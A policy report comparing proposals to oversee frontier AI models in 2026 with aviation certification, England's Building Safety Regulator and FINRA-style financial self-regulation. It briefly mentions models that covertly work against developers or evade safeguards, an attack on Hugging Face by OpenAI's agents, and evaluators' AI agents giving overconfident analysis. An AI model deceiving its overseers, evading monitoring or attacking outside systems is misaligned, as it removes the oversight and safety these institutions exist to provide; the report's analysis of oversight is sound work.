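In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are useful but can kill many people if their makers design them badly. He wanted mandatory testing and a government power to block or reverse the release of a model that fails. TechCentral reported that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind instead favours an industry-funded standards body.

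Anthropic (2026) detailed its plan in June in its *Advanced AI Framework*. The rules would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on research and development. The developers would test for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. They would publish a risk report every six months, and at least one outside evaluator would review it. The evaluator would see the unredacted report and the developer's most capable models.

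The framework offers several ways to give an agency power over unsafe models. In one, the agency could act if a developer skipped a required evaluation, used an evaluator that was unqualified or had a conflict of interest, or gave the evaluator too little time or access. It could also act if the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe. Remedies would include fines, a ban on releasing further models and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. To prevent abuse, lawmakers could require the agency to go to court.

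Another suggested safeguard would forbid the agency to act on its own assessment of risk. That would make the agency weaker than the FAA, which can ground an aircraft on its own judgement. If the developer and its evaluator both missed a dangerous ability, the agency could not act, even if its own staff had found it. The safeguard protects developers from political interference, but it also removes the independent check that the FAA lacked on MCAS.

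Anthropic gives no budget, staff number or fee for the agency. It suggests paying evaluators with government money or through an industry fund, so that none depends on a single developer. It also proposes having officials rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random. It would like the government to be able to evaluate models itself eventually. In aviation terms, outside specialists would start with most of the expertise and the regulator would have to catch up. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts Anthropic's plan with one that OpenAI published eight days earlier, in which the evaluator cannot block a release. The paper also observes that most of the institutions such a regime needs do not exist yet.

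The FAA's 2019 estimate comes to $180,000 a year for each extra employee. At that rate, the $10 million budget of the US government's AI testing centre would pay for about 55 employees and nothing else, which is close to the size of the FAA office that oversaw Boeing.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On September 12, 2026, Amodei promised to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic without waiting for a law, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match this with "employee-like access". Six days later, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first partner. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. The evaluators would watch models during training and speak directly to employees.

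Anthropic pays Accenture itself, though it says that pooled or government funding should replace this in the long term (The Straits Times, *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*). The two companies have also had a joint business group since December 2025 (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*). On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers published a letter saying that evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a standard Accenture does not appear to meet.

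METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, is by contrast funded by donations. It accepts no payment from AI companies, although they give it access and free use of their models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's staff and investors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. The team's six members have nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk staff, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

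METR had already spent about 11 weeks on a separate study of Anthropic's internal data, and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the missing details could help competitors go faster and so increase the danger.

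OpenAI chose four organisations and named them on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that assessors can receive source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, depending on what each evaluation needs.

| Assessor at OpenAI | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Six people for four months |
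| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December, unpaid |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI keeps considerable control. It approves Transluce's staff, decides on their requests for more access, and can ask for redactions. Transluce cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. But in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce promises to disclose which requests OpenAI refused, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. Transluce also says there that the access is not "employee-like". According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can publish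 what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that Altman had not kept his promise.

Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI fired from its safety staff, called the September pledge an "overpromise" that the company was abandoning. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements, as Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported.

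### Delegates with no regulator behind them

Embedded evaluators are more independent than Boeing's authorised engineers in one way. Their own organisations employ them, so a developer cannot cut their salaries or pass them over for promotion. The developer can still decline to renew the arrangement, which matters more to Accenture, a paid contractor, than to METR.

They also have far less power than Boeing's engineers. When a Boeing engineer refuses to make a finding, the aircraft cannot get its certificate until someone resolves the problem. If Apollo concluded that a model was evading OpenAI's safeguards, it could tell OpenAI and, after redactions, the public, but it could not stop OpenAI from using or releasing the model. No American law requires either company to send the unredacted findings to a regulator.

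The pledges improve on the MAX case in one respect: Transluce and METR can say publicly what they were not allowed to see or publish, while the FAA's engineers did not know they were missing anything. Such disclosure helps only if somebody has the authority to demand what was withheld. The 2020 aviation act suggests the minimum requirements: a duty to tell the regulator about important changes, protection for the people who do the checking, and a bar on delegating new kinds of risk before the regulator understands them. A frontier model can change with each round of training, so its developer would have to report changes far more often than an aircraft manufacturer does.

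A regulator would also need specialists who could repeat some of the tests. That may be harder than in aviation, where engineers know fairly well how to test a wing or an engine. Evaluators told NPR that test results often provide little information about how a model will behave outside the test (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). Outside experts also delegate some of their work. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated the Hugging Face attack by OpenAI's agents. They had six days on site and so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). A regulator that received such a report would have to check the analysis done by the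 evaluators' AI agents as well as the developer's work.

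## The Building Safety Regulator in England: delay at a new approval stage

Since October 2023, England's Building Safety Regulator (BSR) has had to approve the design before work can start on any high-rise residential building. It charges applicants for the hours it spends on each review. By autumn 2025, a typical approval for a new building took 43 weeks, although the law allows 12. A licensing body for frontier AI would start in a similar position, with a new standard to apply, few qualified reviewers and companies that could not proceed without its consent.

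### From Grenfell to Gateway 2

A fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, killed 72 people in June 2017. Designing Buildings' *The Building Safety Regulator* says one of the failings the fire exposed was that companies could choose their own building inspectors. Parliament created the Building Safety Regulator (BSR) through the Building Safety Act 2022 and placed it inside the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplaces.

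The BSR examines a project at three "gateways": at the planning stage, before construction and before anyone moves in. Its rules cover buildings that have at least seven storeys or reach 18 metres, if they contain two or more homes or are a hospital or care home. They apply to repairs and alterations as well as new towers. Gateway 2, the check before construction, works like this:

1. The applicant submits detailed plans, a fire safety strategy, a procedure for controlling later design changes and a declaration that the people doing the work are competent.
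2. BSR staff check that all the required documents are there. If not, the application is invalid.
3. A BSR employee, the regulatory lead, assembles a team with a building inspector, a fire engineer and a structural engineer. Under the original system, these specialists came from councils, fire services and private firms.
4. The team assesses the design, often asking for more information, and the BSR approves or rejects it. It has 12 weeks for a new building and eight for a refurbishment.

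Under the charging scheme that the Building Safety Regulator (2026) introduced in April, an applicant pays £195 on filing and £156 for each hour that BSR staff work, plus the cost of outside specialists. The London Borough of Richmond upon Thames charges £183 an hour for a building control officer (*Building Safety Regulator Hourly Rate 2026/2027*). A review that took 100 hours of BSR staff time and 200 hours of a Richmond officer's time would cost the applicant about £52,400. The scheme aims to recover full costs over time.

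### Waiting times since 2023

Few applications arrived in the first six months, because developers had rushed to file under the old rules. By autumn 2024, the BSR was taking 16 or 17 weeks just to check that the documents were complete, its officials told the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee on September 9, 2025 (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2025). A year later, the median time to a decision was 43 weeks nationally and 48 in London.

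The table below combines the Building Safety Regulator's *Building control approval application data October 2025* (2025) with later releases. These include its figures for late June (Building Safety Regulator, 2026) and its newest release, *Building control approval application data* (2026). Remediation here means repairs to the outside of existing buildings, such as replacing dangerous cladding.

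| | Autumn 2025 | June 28, 2026 | November 1, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New buildings and conversions: open cases | 152 | 138 | 183 |
| Median time | 43 weeks | 22 weeks | 20 weeks |
| Remediation: open cases | 253 | 342 | 292 |
| Median time | 44 weeks | 35 weeks | 32 weeks |
| Internal works: open cases | – | 952 | 1,116 |
| Median time | – | 28 weeks | 30 weeks |

Decisions on new buildings sped up the most, but they still take eight weeks longer than the law allows. The total caseload grew from 1,505 in late June to 1,706 on October 5, according to BCIS's *Latest building control approval application data* (2026).

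The medians cover only cases decided in the previous 12 weeks, so they can rise when the BSR clears old applications. In spring 2026 the median for remediation rose from 36 to 46 weeks, as the roofing trade body NFRC (2026) reported, while the BSR was working through cases from 2024. The BSR's claim that remediation applications submitted in 2026 take only 22 to 26 weeks is biased downward, because by November 1 none could have waited longer than ten months and the slowest were still undecided.

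### Causes of the delay

England has few people qualified to assess high-rises. Only "class 3" inspectors could do so, and Andy Roe, who chairs the BSR, told the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee on October 28, 2025 that there were about 650 of them. About 200 worked in senior management, he said, which left about 450 (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2025).

The BSR also used these specialists inefficiently. Setting up a team took six weeks, half the statutory period, and its members had other work for their own employers. Roe compared the arrangement to running a football team without choosing the players. In early 2024 two private firms stopped providing building control, and about 50 projects, including some finished buildings, passed to the BSR without any of the earlier assessments.

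Many applications were poor. About 40 percent failed the initial document check, and that share had hardly changed by September 2025. One applicant wrote, "It complies with the building regulations. That's all you need to know." The BSR rejected roughly another 30 percent after a technical assessment. Apps's *‘Assure yourself, and you will have a much easier time assuring us’* reports examples from Tim Galloway, a BSR deputy director. In one, the applicant's own analysis showed that the smoke control system would push smoke into the escape routes. In others, applicants could not show that new cladding would be less combustible than the cladding it replaced.

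Applicants had some excuse, because nobody had clearly defined what counted as sufficient proof. English building regulations mostly state an outcome, such as adequate fire resistance, and let the designer choose how to achieve it. Roe said that two good structural engineers could reach the same outcome by different routes, and applicants complained that different teams gave contradictory answers on similar projects. A House of Lords committee investigating the delays found the BSR's guidance too unclear, according to The Construction Index's *Building Safety Regulator delays unacceptable says Lords committee*. Better guidance could prevent some technical rejections, but unclear guidance is a weaker explanation for missing documents, because the law lists the documents required.

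Minor works went through the same process as new towers, and renovating a bathroom in a high-rise flat could require a specialist team. Internal works, a category that also included hospital projects, made up 517 of the 677 applications received in the main categories in the 12 weeks to late June 2026, and about 64 percent of decisions. Building Engineer's *Lords urge staged Gateway 2 approval to unlock design and build delivery* reports that the committee wanted to send low-risk jobs such as new kitchens and bathrooms back to local councils.

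For new buildings, the way the BSR organised its teams probably caused more of the delay than incomplete applications did. Approval times halved after it brought specialists in-house, even though 47 percent of all applications were still invalid or withdrawn between May and August 2026, according to the trade body FIS (2026). But most of those were for internal works, and developers of new towers may have improved their applications faster than other applicants.

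### Why fees did not supply reviewers

The BSR could charge for every hour of review from the start, but it collected only the small filing charge while an application waited for a reviewer. A new regulator that charges by the hour therefore needs other funding to recruit staff before the work arrives. The reforms the UK government announced in June 2025 included additional investment in capacity.

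Recruitment was slow even with money available. BSR officials told the Lords that hiring a civil servant takes six months, and that it takes another three months for the new employee's cases to be decided. The BSR chose to expand in summer 2024, when it was making about 50 decisions a month, and it made 209 in August 2025.

Higher fees also could not quickly increase the number of class 3 inspectors. If the BSR hired one from a council, the council lost someone who might already have been reviewing BSR cases. Private firms could outbid both, and a consultant quoted in Inside Housing's *Capacity must increase at Building Safety Regulator as delays ‘causing real problems’* feared that inspectors would leave for better pay at those firms. Increasing the national supply requires training new inspectors, which fees could fund, but the training takes longer than a 12-week review.

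Headcounts can overstate the available capacity. In the 12 weeks to late June 2026, 493 people from outside organisations worked on applications, but only 220 did so in the final week. The 36 building inspectors in the BSR's integrated teams were equivalent to about 24 full-time staff.

### Waits near full capacity

Even a regulator with slightly more capacity than it needs on average can have long queues. Suppose that one review team can decide 10 cases a month. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time from submission to decision, in months, is:

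time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

Multiplying that time by the monthly arrivals gives the average number of open cases.

| Arrivals a month | Average time | Average open cases |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 months | 1 |
| 8 | 0.5 months | 4 |
| 9 | 1 month | 9 |
| 9.5 | 2 months | 19 |
| 9.9 | 10 months | 99 |

Increasing arrivals from 8 to 9.5 a month, or 19 percent, quadruples the time. Applications arrive unevenly, and the team can't save idle hours from a quiet week for a busy one. A team that is nearly always busy has little spare time to clear a backlog. If 20 extra cases arrived at once, a team with 8 regular arrivals a month could clear them in about 10 months, because it has room for two more a month. With 9.5 regular arrivals, it would need about 40 months.

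The formula assumes that cases arrive independently at a steady average rate, that most reviews are short but a few are very long, and that one team handles cases one at a time in order of arrival. It also assumes that no applicant gives up and that capacity exceeds arrivals. If arrivals equal or exceed capacity, the backlog grows without limit. The formula cannot predict the BSR's waits, because the BSR has many teams, gives priority to new buildings and spends part of each review waiting for the applicant to reply. With several teams, waits still rise steeply, but only when the system is closer to full capacity.

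A small increase in capacity or a small drop in arrivals can also shorten waits considerably. If 9.5 cases arrive each month, raising capacity from 10 cases a month to 11 cuts the average time per case from two months to 20 days. Reducing arrivals by one case a month has the same effect. Taking bathroom renovations out of the process could therefore shorten waits as much as hiring, to the extent that the same reviewers handle them and the remaining cases.

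The BSR made a similar calculation for internal works. It multiplied about 43 new applications a week by a median approval time of 28 weeks and expected at least 1,200 open cases, but it had 952. One likely reason is that the median covers only approved applications, while many others leave early because they are invalid or withdrawn.

Applications surged in 2026 as developers hurried to apply before the government introduced the Building Safety Levy on October 1, much as immigrants to the United States did before the 2007 fee increase. The levy is a charge on new homes that funds repairs to unsafe buildings, not the BSR. Applications for high-rise buildings rose from 17 in July to 64 in September, then fell to six in October. At the latest rate of 42 decisions in 12 weeks, the BSR would take about a year to decide the 183 open cases for new buildings. Some will prove invalid, but the 20-week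 median will probably rise in 2027 unless the BSR speeds up.

### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

The government changed the BSR's leadership in summer 2025. Roe and the new chief executive, Charlie Pugsley, had both attended the Grenfell fire with the fire service. From August 4, new-build applications went to a central "innovation unit" with its own inspectors and engineers, which removed most of the six-week set-up. Staff could also phone or meet designers instead of exchanging letters.

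The unit aimed for 13 weeks. Roe told the Lords in October that all its cases were within the statutory period, but the unit was only 12 weeks old, so hardly any case could have missed it yet. By the following summer its median time was 22 weeks, which Housing Today (2026) noted was still about half the earlier figure.

For remediation and other work outside the unit, the BSR began sending batches of 20 to 40 applications to large engineering firms, with a regulatory lead overseeing them. It also published guidance with the Construction Leadership Council, an industry body, and let less senior inspectors handle small jobs. In spring 2026 the government consulted on requiring fewer documents for some work in existing buildings and eventually moving small jobs out of the regime, according to the law firm BCLP (2026). Approval for internal works still took 30 weeks in November.

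The UK government's *Progress report September 2026* (2026) records that the BSR left the HSE for a new public body in January 2026 and that its staff followed in June. The move might help in the long run by giving the BSR its own board, but it cannot explain the first gains, because the innovation unit started months earlier and the backlog of older new-build cases had fallen from 91 to 29 by January 20.

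The BSR rejected 61 percent of the new-build applications it decided in August 2025, but only 5 percent of those it decided in the 12 weeks to November 1, 2026. These rates exclude invalid and withdrawn applications. If those are included, the approval rate for new-build cases closed between April and June 2026 is 61 percent, not the published 89 percent. For internal works, it is about a third, not the published 73 percent.

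Better applications may explain much of the increase, but the BSR also used "approval with requirements" more often, which lets it approve a design on condition that the applicant settles specified details later. The BSR's *Building Control Approval application data* (2025) reported that many approvals that autumn used this route. Approving this way can prevent a minor detail from delaying a whole tower, but it also postpones some checks until construction is under way.

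The effect on safety is still uncertain. The BSR could have met its deadlines sooner by rejecting incomplete designs instead of asking for more information, but residents would then have waited longer for repairs. Slow reviews were also dangerous. Specification Online's *Building Safety Regulator delays unacceptable says Lords Committee* (2025) reports that they left people living behind unsafe cladding. By November 2026 no new building that had passed Gateway 2 had reached the final inspection at Gateway 3, so nobody had yet checked a finished building from the faster process against its approved design.

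## Financial supervision and the proposal for an industry-funded AI standards body

American stockbrokers pay for a private organisation that writes and enforces their rules under government supervision. In the summer of 2026 Google, the head of its DeepMind laboratory and the US Treasury secretary each backed a similar body to vet frontier AI models. By early December no statute or executive order had created one. Banking is a harder test of this funding model than brokerage, because many American banks pay their supervisor and can also switch to another.

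### How FINRA works

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a nonprofit corporation, is the best-known American self-regulatory organization. It took its present form in 2007, when the brokers' association merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange. It oversees more than 3,000 firms and 600,000 people who sell securities. A brokerage that deals with the public generally has to join, so membership works as a licence.

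The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA at each stage:

1. FINRA drafts a rule and files it with the SEC, which publishes it for comment.
2. The SEC approves or rejects the rule. It has 45 days, which it can extend to as many as 240. It can also add to or delete FINRA's existing rules.
3. FINRA's examiners inspect the firms. Most disciplinary cases end in a settlement, and a hearing panel decides the others. Penalties include fines, suspension and expulsion.
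4. A firm that loses can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

FINRA receives no appropriation. Most of its money comes from levies on member firms, based on their revenue, number of registered staff and securities sales. It also charges user fees for services such as registering a broker or reviewing an advertisement. FINRA has spent well over $1 billion a year in the 2020s, more than 100 times the budget of CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models. Fines came to roughly $90 million in 2023. FINRA leaves them out of its operating budget and spends them on one-off projects, so its examiners' salaries don't depend on finding violations.

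FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, according to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026). Public governors can't have a significant business relationship with a member firm. The firms elect most of the industry governors in groups by size, which keeps the largest brokers from taking every seat.

This structure has not prevented serious failures. Allen Stanford, a Texas financier, ran a $7 billion fraud partly through a brokerage that FINRA oversaw. A committee of FINRA's board found in 2009 that staff had received warnings from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005. The staff had hesitated partly because they doubted that the product, certificates of deposit from Stanford's bank in Antigua, fell within FINRA's authority. The SEC's inspector general reported in 2010 that SEC examiners had suspected a fraud since 1997. The case is poor evidence for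 preferring either a private or a government regulator, since both missed chances to stop the fraud.

FINRA admits firms and individuals and monitors their conduct, but it does not test each investment before customers can buy it. If the proposed AI body examined every frontier model before release, its work would be closer to the FDA's, although its member-elected board and levy would be modeled on FINRA's.

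### Google, Hassabis, OpenAI and the Treasury

In June, Google published a framework proposing an organisation with FINRA's structure, which it called a "FARO". Thomas, a Harvard law graduate who had proposed an AI version of FINRA in April, notes that Google would apply the rules to foreign models too. In the long run, Google wanted each country to test its own companies' models and recognise other countries' approvals.

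In an essay on July 14, Demis Hassabis, then running Google DeepMind, described how the proposed standards body would review models. Developers would share a model with the body up to 30 days before release, and the body would test it for cyber and biological dangers and for deception. Independent technical experts would hold a majority on the board. As TechCentral reported, participation would be voluntary until the testing had been shown to work. After that, every frontier model, American or foreign, open or closed, would have to pass before entering the US market. Start-ups and academic systems would be exempt. The industry would pay for the staff and computing, and Hassabis wanted the body running by the end of the year.

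Once passing review became compulsory, a shortage of testers would delay releases, so the plan would need a rule for reviews that run past 30 days.

OpenAI supported the general direction. Altman welcomed the essay and had already called for an international forum led by the United States. In its policy paper, OpenAI wanted the government to build on CAISI's expertise, according to Thomas. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised the plan, and Elon Musk called it a good starting point. Amodei still preferred a federal agency, patterned on aviation regulation, that could itself block a model.

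Three days after the essay, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan within the government (Claims Journal, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, 2026). The new regulator would answer to the SEC. The plan was meant to reassure both banks worried about cyberattacks and developers who had found the June interventions erratic. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing it, but nobody had settled how to fund the body, what it would test or what the SEC would do.

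The SEC, the proposed supervisor, has overseen self-regulatory organizations for decades, but Thomas points out that it lacks the technical staff and security clearances to judge tests for cyber or biological threats. He would move CAISI's testing group out of the standards agency NIST and make it the supervisor instead.

### How the federal plan stalled

The administration turned the idea into a draft executive order, which circulated internally in August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. During the week of August 17, Trump called Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta. The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026) relays a White House official's account that Zuckerberg argued the body's appointees should share Trump's preference for light regulation, but did not ask him to drop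 the plan.

Musk and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia also raised concerns with the president. Together the three executives stalled the plan, according to people quoted in Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*. Musk had publicly welcomed Hassabis's version only weeks earlier. The episode matters for the funding question because it shows that a company with access to the president can weaken a regulator it does not fund. None of the three executives had to threaten to withhold a fee.

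Google, OpenAI and Anthropic then went ahead with a standards body on their own. OpenAI confirmed the work on September 15, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* gave the body's provisional name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), and a target launch between the end of 2026 and early 2027. The companies had originally wanted federal oversight, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026), but the new body would have none, and its enforcement powers were still undefined.

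SAFA would set standards for outside testing and for reporting safety incidents, certify auditors, and work out how developers should keep their existing promises. 李's Chinese summary of the report, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that the working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. Some members thought CAISI had too few resources for the job. They did not expect the first round of assessments to include Meta or many developers of open models.

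An industry body without a government supervisor lacks most of what makes FINRA effective. The companies already had a joint safety group, the Frontier Model Forum, but an earlier Lawfare article observed that it lacked legal authority, compulsory membership and official oversight. SAFA would also lack all three under the published plans.

### The White House accord

The accord that Trump and six companies signed on September 29 went in a different direction, because it created no common regulator at all. Each signatory promised four layers of control:

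- internal monitoring of its models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and for hacking that the company did not intend;
- a team that checks whether this monitoring works;
- an outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the company's board to receive the reports and see that problems are fixed.

The companies would also meet to agree on standards. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord appoints no common auditor and sets no testing method. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes a clause saying that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law later.

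The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on October 4, took over the follow-up. It reports to him and Wiles, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Its head, Jay Clayton, chaired the SEC, which supervises FINRA, from 2017 to 2020. Daws (2026) reported in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton might allow the industry to set up a self-regulatory organization.

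On December 3 the Force and the signatories agreed that the companies would hire an external auditor by December 31 and have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies would also aim for a first meeting of the board committees by the end of January.

| Plan | Who pays | Supervisor | Participation | Position in early December 2026 |
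|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | Industry | US government | Voluntary, later compulsory | Not adopted |
| Treasury-backed regulator | Undecided | SEC | Undecided | Draft order stalled |
| SAFA | Not announced | None | Undecided | Planned launch by early 2027 |
| White House accord | Each company, for its own auditor | None with legal powers | Voluntary | First deadlines set |

The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reported that Hassabis stepped down in August from running Google's AI work to spend more time on policy. Amodei wrote on November 30 that only a law could secure wide compliance, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

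New bills in Congress proposed a regulator inside the Commerce Department. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan draft in the House, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) considered the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the proposals but criticised the 18-month wait before most of it would take effect.

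### Washington Mutual and its regulator

Until 2011 the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), a federal agency, supervised savings banks that specialised in mortgages, known as thrifts. It funded itself by charging them fees twice a year based on their size and condition. Washington Mutual was by far the largest thrift, with about $300 billion in assets. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found in *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011) that the bank supplied between 12 and 15 percent of the agency's revenue.

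Between 2004 and 2008, examiners at the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) recorded more than 500 serious deficiencies at Washington Mutual, including careless lending and weak controls on fraud. Their superiors accepted the bank's promises to improve and took no formal enforcement action until 2008. When the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which would have to cover depositors' losses, sought to examine the bank more closely, the OTS restricted its access to loan files. In an email, the OTS director called the bank's chief executive his largest constituent by assets. Washington Mutual collapsed in September 2008 in the largest bank failure in American history.

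A regulator that depends on fees can lose them when a firm switches to another regulator, as happened with Countrywide, then the country's largest mortgage lender. In March 2007 Countrywide exchanged its national bank charter for a thrift charter, which moved it and its fees from the OCC, the supervisor of national banks, to the OTS, the supervisor of thrifts. Company executives told the *Washington Post* in 2008 that the OTS had presented itself as the less antagonistic regulator. Countrywide's losses soon forced it to sell itself to Bank of America. Congress abolished the OTS in the financial reform law of 2010 and made it harder for a troubled bank to change its charter.

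The Senate investigation shows that the agency deferred to a major payer, but it does not isolate the fee as the cause. The agency's leaders also believed in light supervision, and house prices had been rising for years. Regulators that depended less on mortgage lenders' fees also misjudged the market. The most useful comparison is with the FDIC, which looked at the same bank at the same time, stood to lose money if the bank failed, and wanted a harsher rating.

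### Evidence on fees and supervisory strictness

Roni Kisin and Asaf Manela tested the role of fees more directly in *Funding and Incentives of Regulators*. Large banks pay higher fees than small ones but also differ from them in many other ways, so the study used features of the supervisors' fee schedules that change what a bank pays without a matching change in the bank. Supervisors were more lenient towards banks that paid higher fees, and those banks took more risk, partly by borrowing more relative to their capital. These supervisors could lose a bank to another agency, so the result is evidence about fees combined with a choice of regulator. A fee alone might have a smaller effect.

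The second study, *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014), compares different supervisors of the same bank. A state-chartered bank has two supervisors, the state's banking department and either the FDIC or the Federal Reserve. For many of these banks, the two take turns as examiner on a fixed schedule of 12 to 18 months. The study uses this rotation because the bank and the rules stay the same, so a regular change in the bank's rating when the examiner changes must come largely from the examiner.

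Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. Banks also reported more bad loans, held more capital and earned lower returns under federal examination. More banks failed where state supervisors were especially lenient compared with federal ones.

The study did not find that self-interest explained this pattern of leniency, although fees could have been a motive, since states typically charge the banks they supervise while the two federal agencies do not bill state banks for examinations. It found no sign, for example, that examiners went easy on banks in the hope of a later job. State supervisors gave more weight to the local economy, and differences in resources explained some of the gap. A state official who closes a bank's credit lines during a recession will face complaints from local businesses. An AI regulator could face similar pressure if a developer's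 failure threatened the stock market, regardless of who funded the regulator.

### Expertise, pay and speed

Supporters of self-regulation argue that the government cannot hire the people it needs. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer earns about $1 million a year and doubts that Congress would ever let civil servants earn that much. One hundred such engineers would cost $100 million a year, ten times CAISI's present budget, excluding computing. A private body could pay these salaries without asking Congress to change the federal pay scale.

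Congress has given financial regulators more flexibility on pay than this argument implies. The OCC and the FDIC set their own pay, the SEC gained similar freedom in 2002, and all three pay more than most federal agencies. But none pays engineers close to $1 million, so Thomas's point holds for the most sought-after specialists, though it is weaker for auditors, lawyers and investigators.

Thomas argues that an industry body can draft rules faster because its members understand the technology. But he also wants the supervisor to approve every rule. If the supervisor followed the SEC's timetable, a rule could wait 240 days after the industry body had finished drafting it. He also concedes that an industry body might write only the minimum. He would therefore let the supervisor request a rule by a deadline and impose its own if the body's response is inadequate.

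Critics doubt that companies will write demanding rules for themselves. Wheeler, the former telecommunications regulator, has argued that international financial standards worked because ignoring them carried real penalties, and that voluntary standards are just suggestions, TechCentral reported. He feared that a process limited to the companies would mainly let governments appear to act.

Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, was "deeply suspicious" of developers who wanted both new regulation and an exemption from antitrust law, and warned that this could look like "moat digging". Without an exemption, rivals who jointly decide when each may release a product might break antitrust law. Ferguson is also one of the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, so SAFA's founders have to persuade him in both roles.

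### Constitutional limits

The law restricts how much power Congress can hand to a private body. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, examines the problem in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026). He takes seriously the arguments for delegation, which are that the government knows less than the developers and writes rules slowly, and that other countries may trust an independent evaluator more than an American agency. But he warns that audited self-regulation has failed in recurring ways and faces constitutional barriers that its advocates may underestimate.

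Under the private nondelegation doctrine, a private body may help to regulate only if a government agency stays in control. In 2022 a federal appeals court struck down the law behind a new self-regulator for horse racing because the supervising agency could not change the self-regulator's rules. Congress responded by giving the agency that power. In 2024 another appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage called Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision, since expulsion would put the firm out of business.

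An AI body that barred a model from the market could face the same objection. Its decision might have to wait for a government review, which would add to the 30 days. If the model was already in use, the danger would continue during the review. Giving the supervisor its own emergency power would solve this, but the government would then need experts who could judge the evidence within hours.

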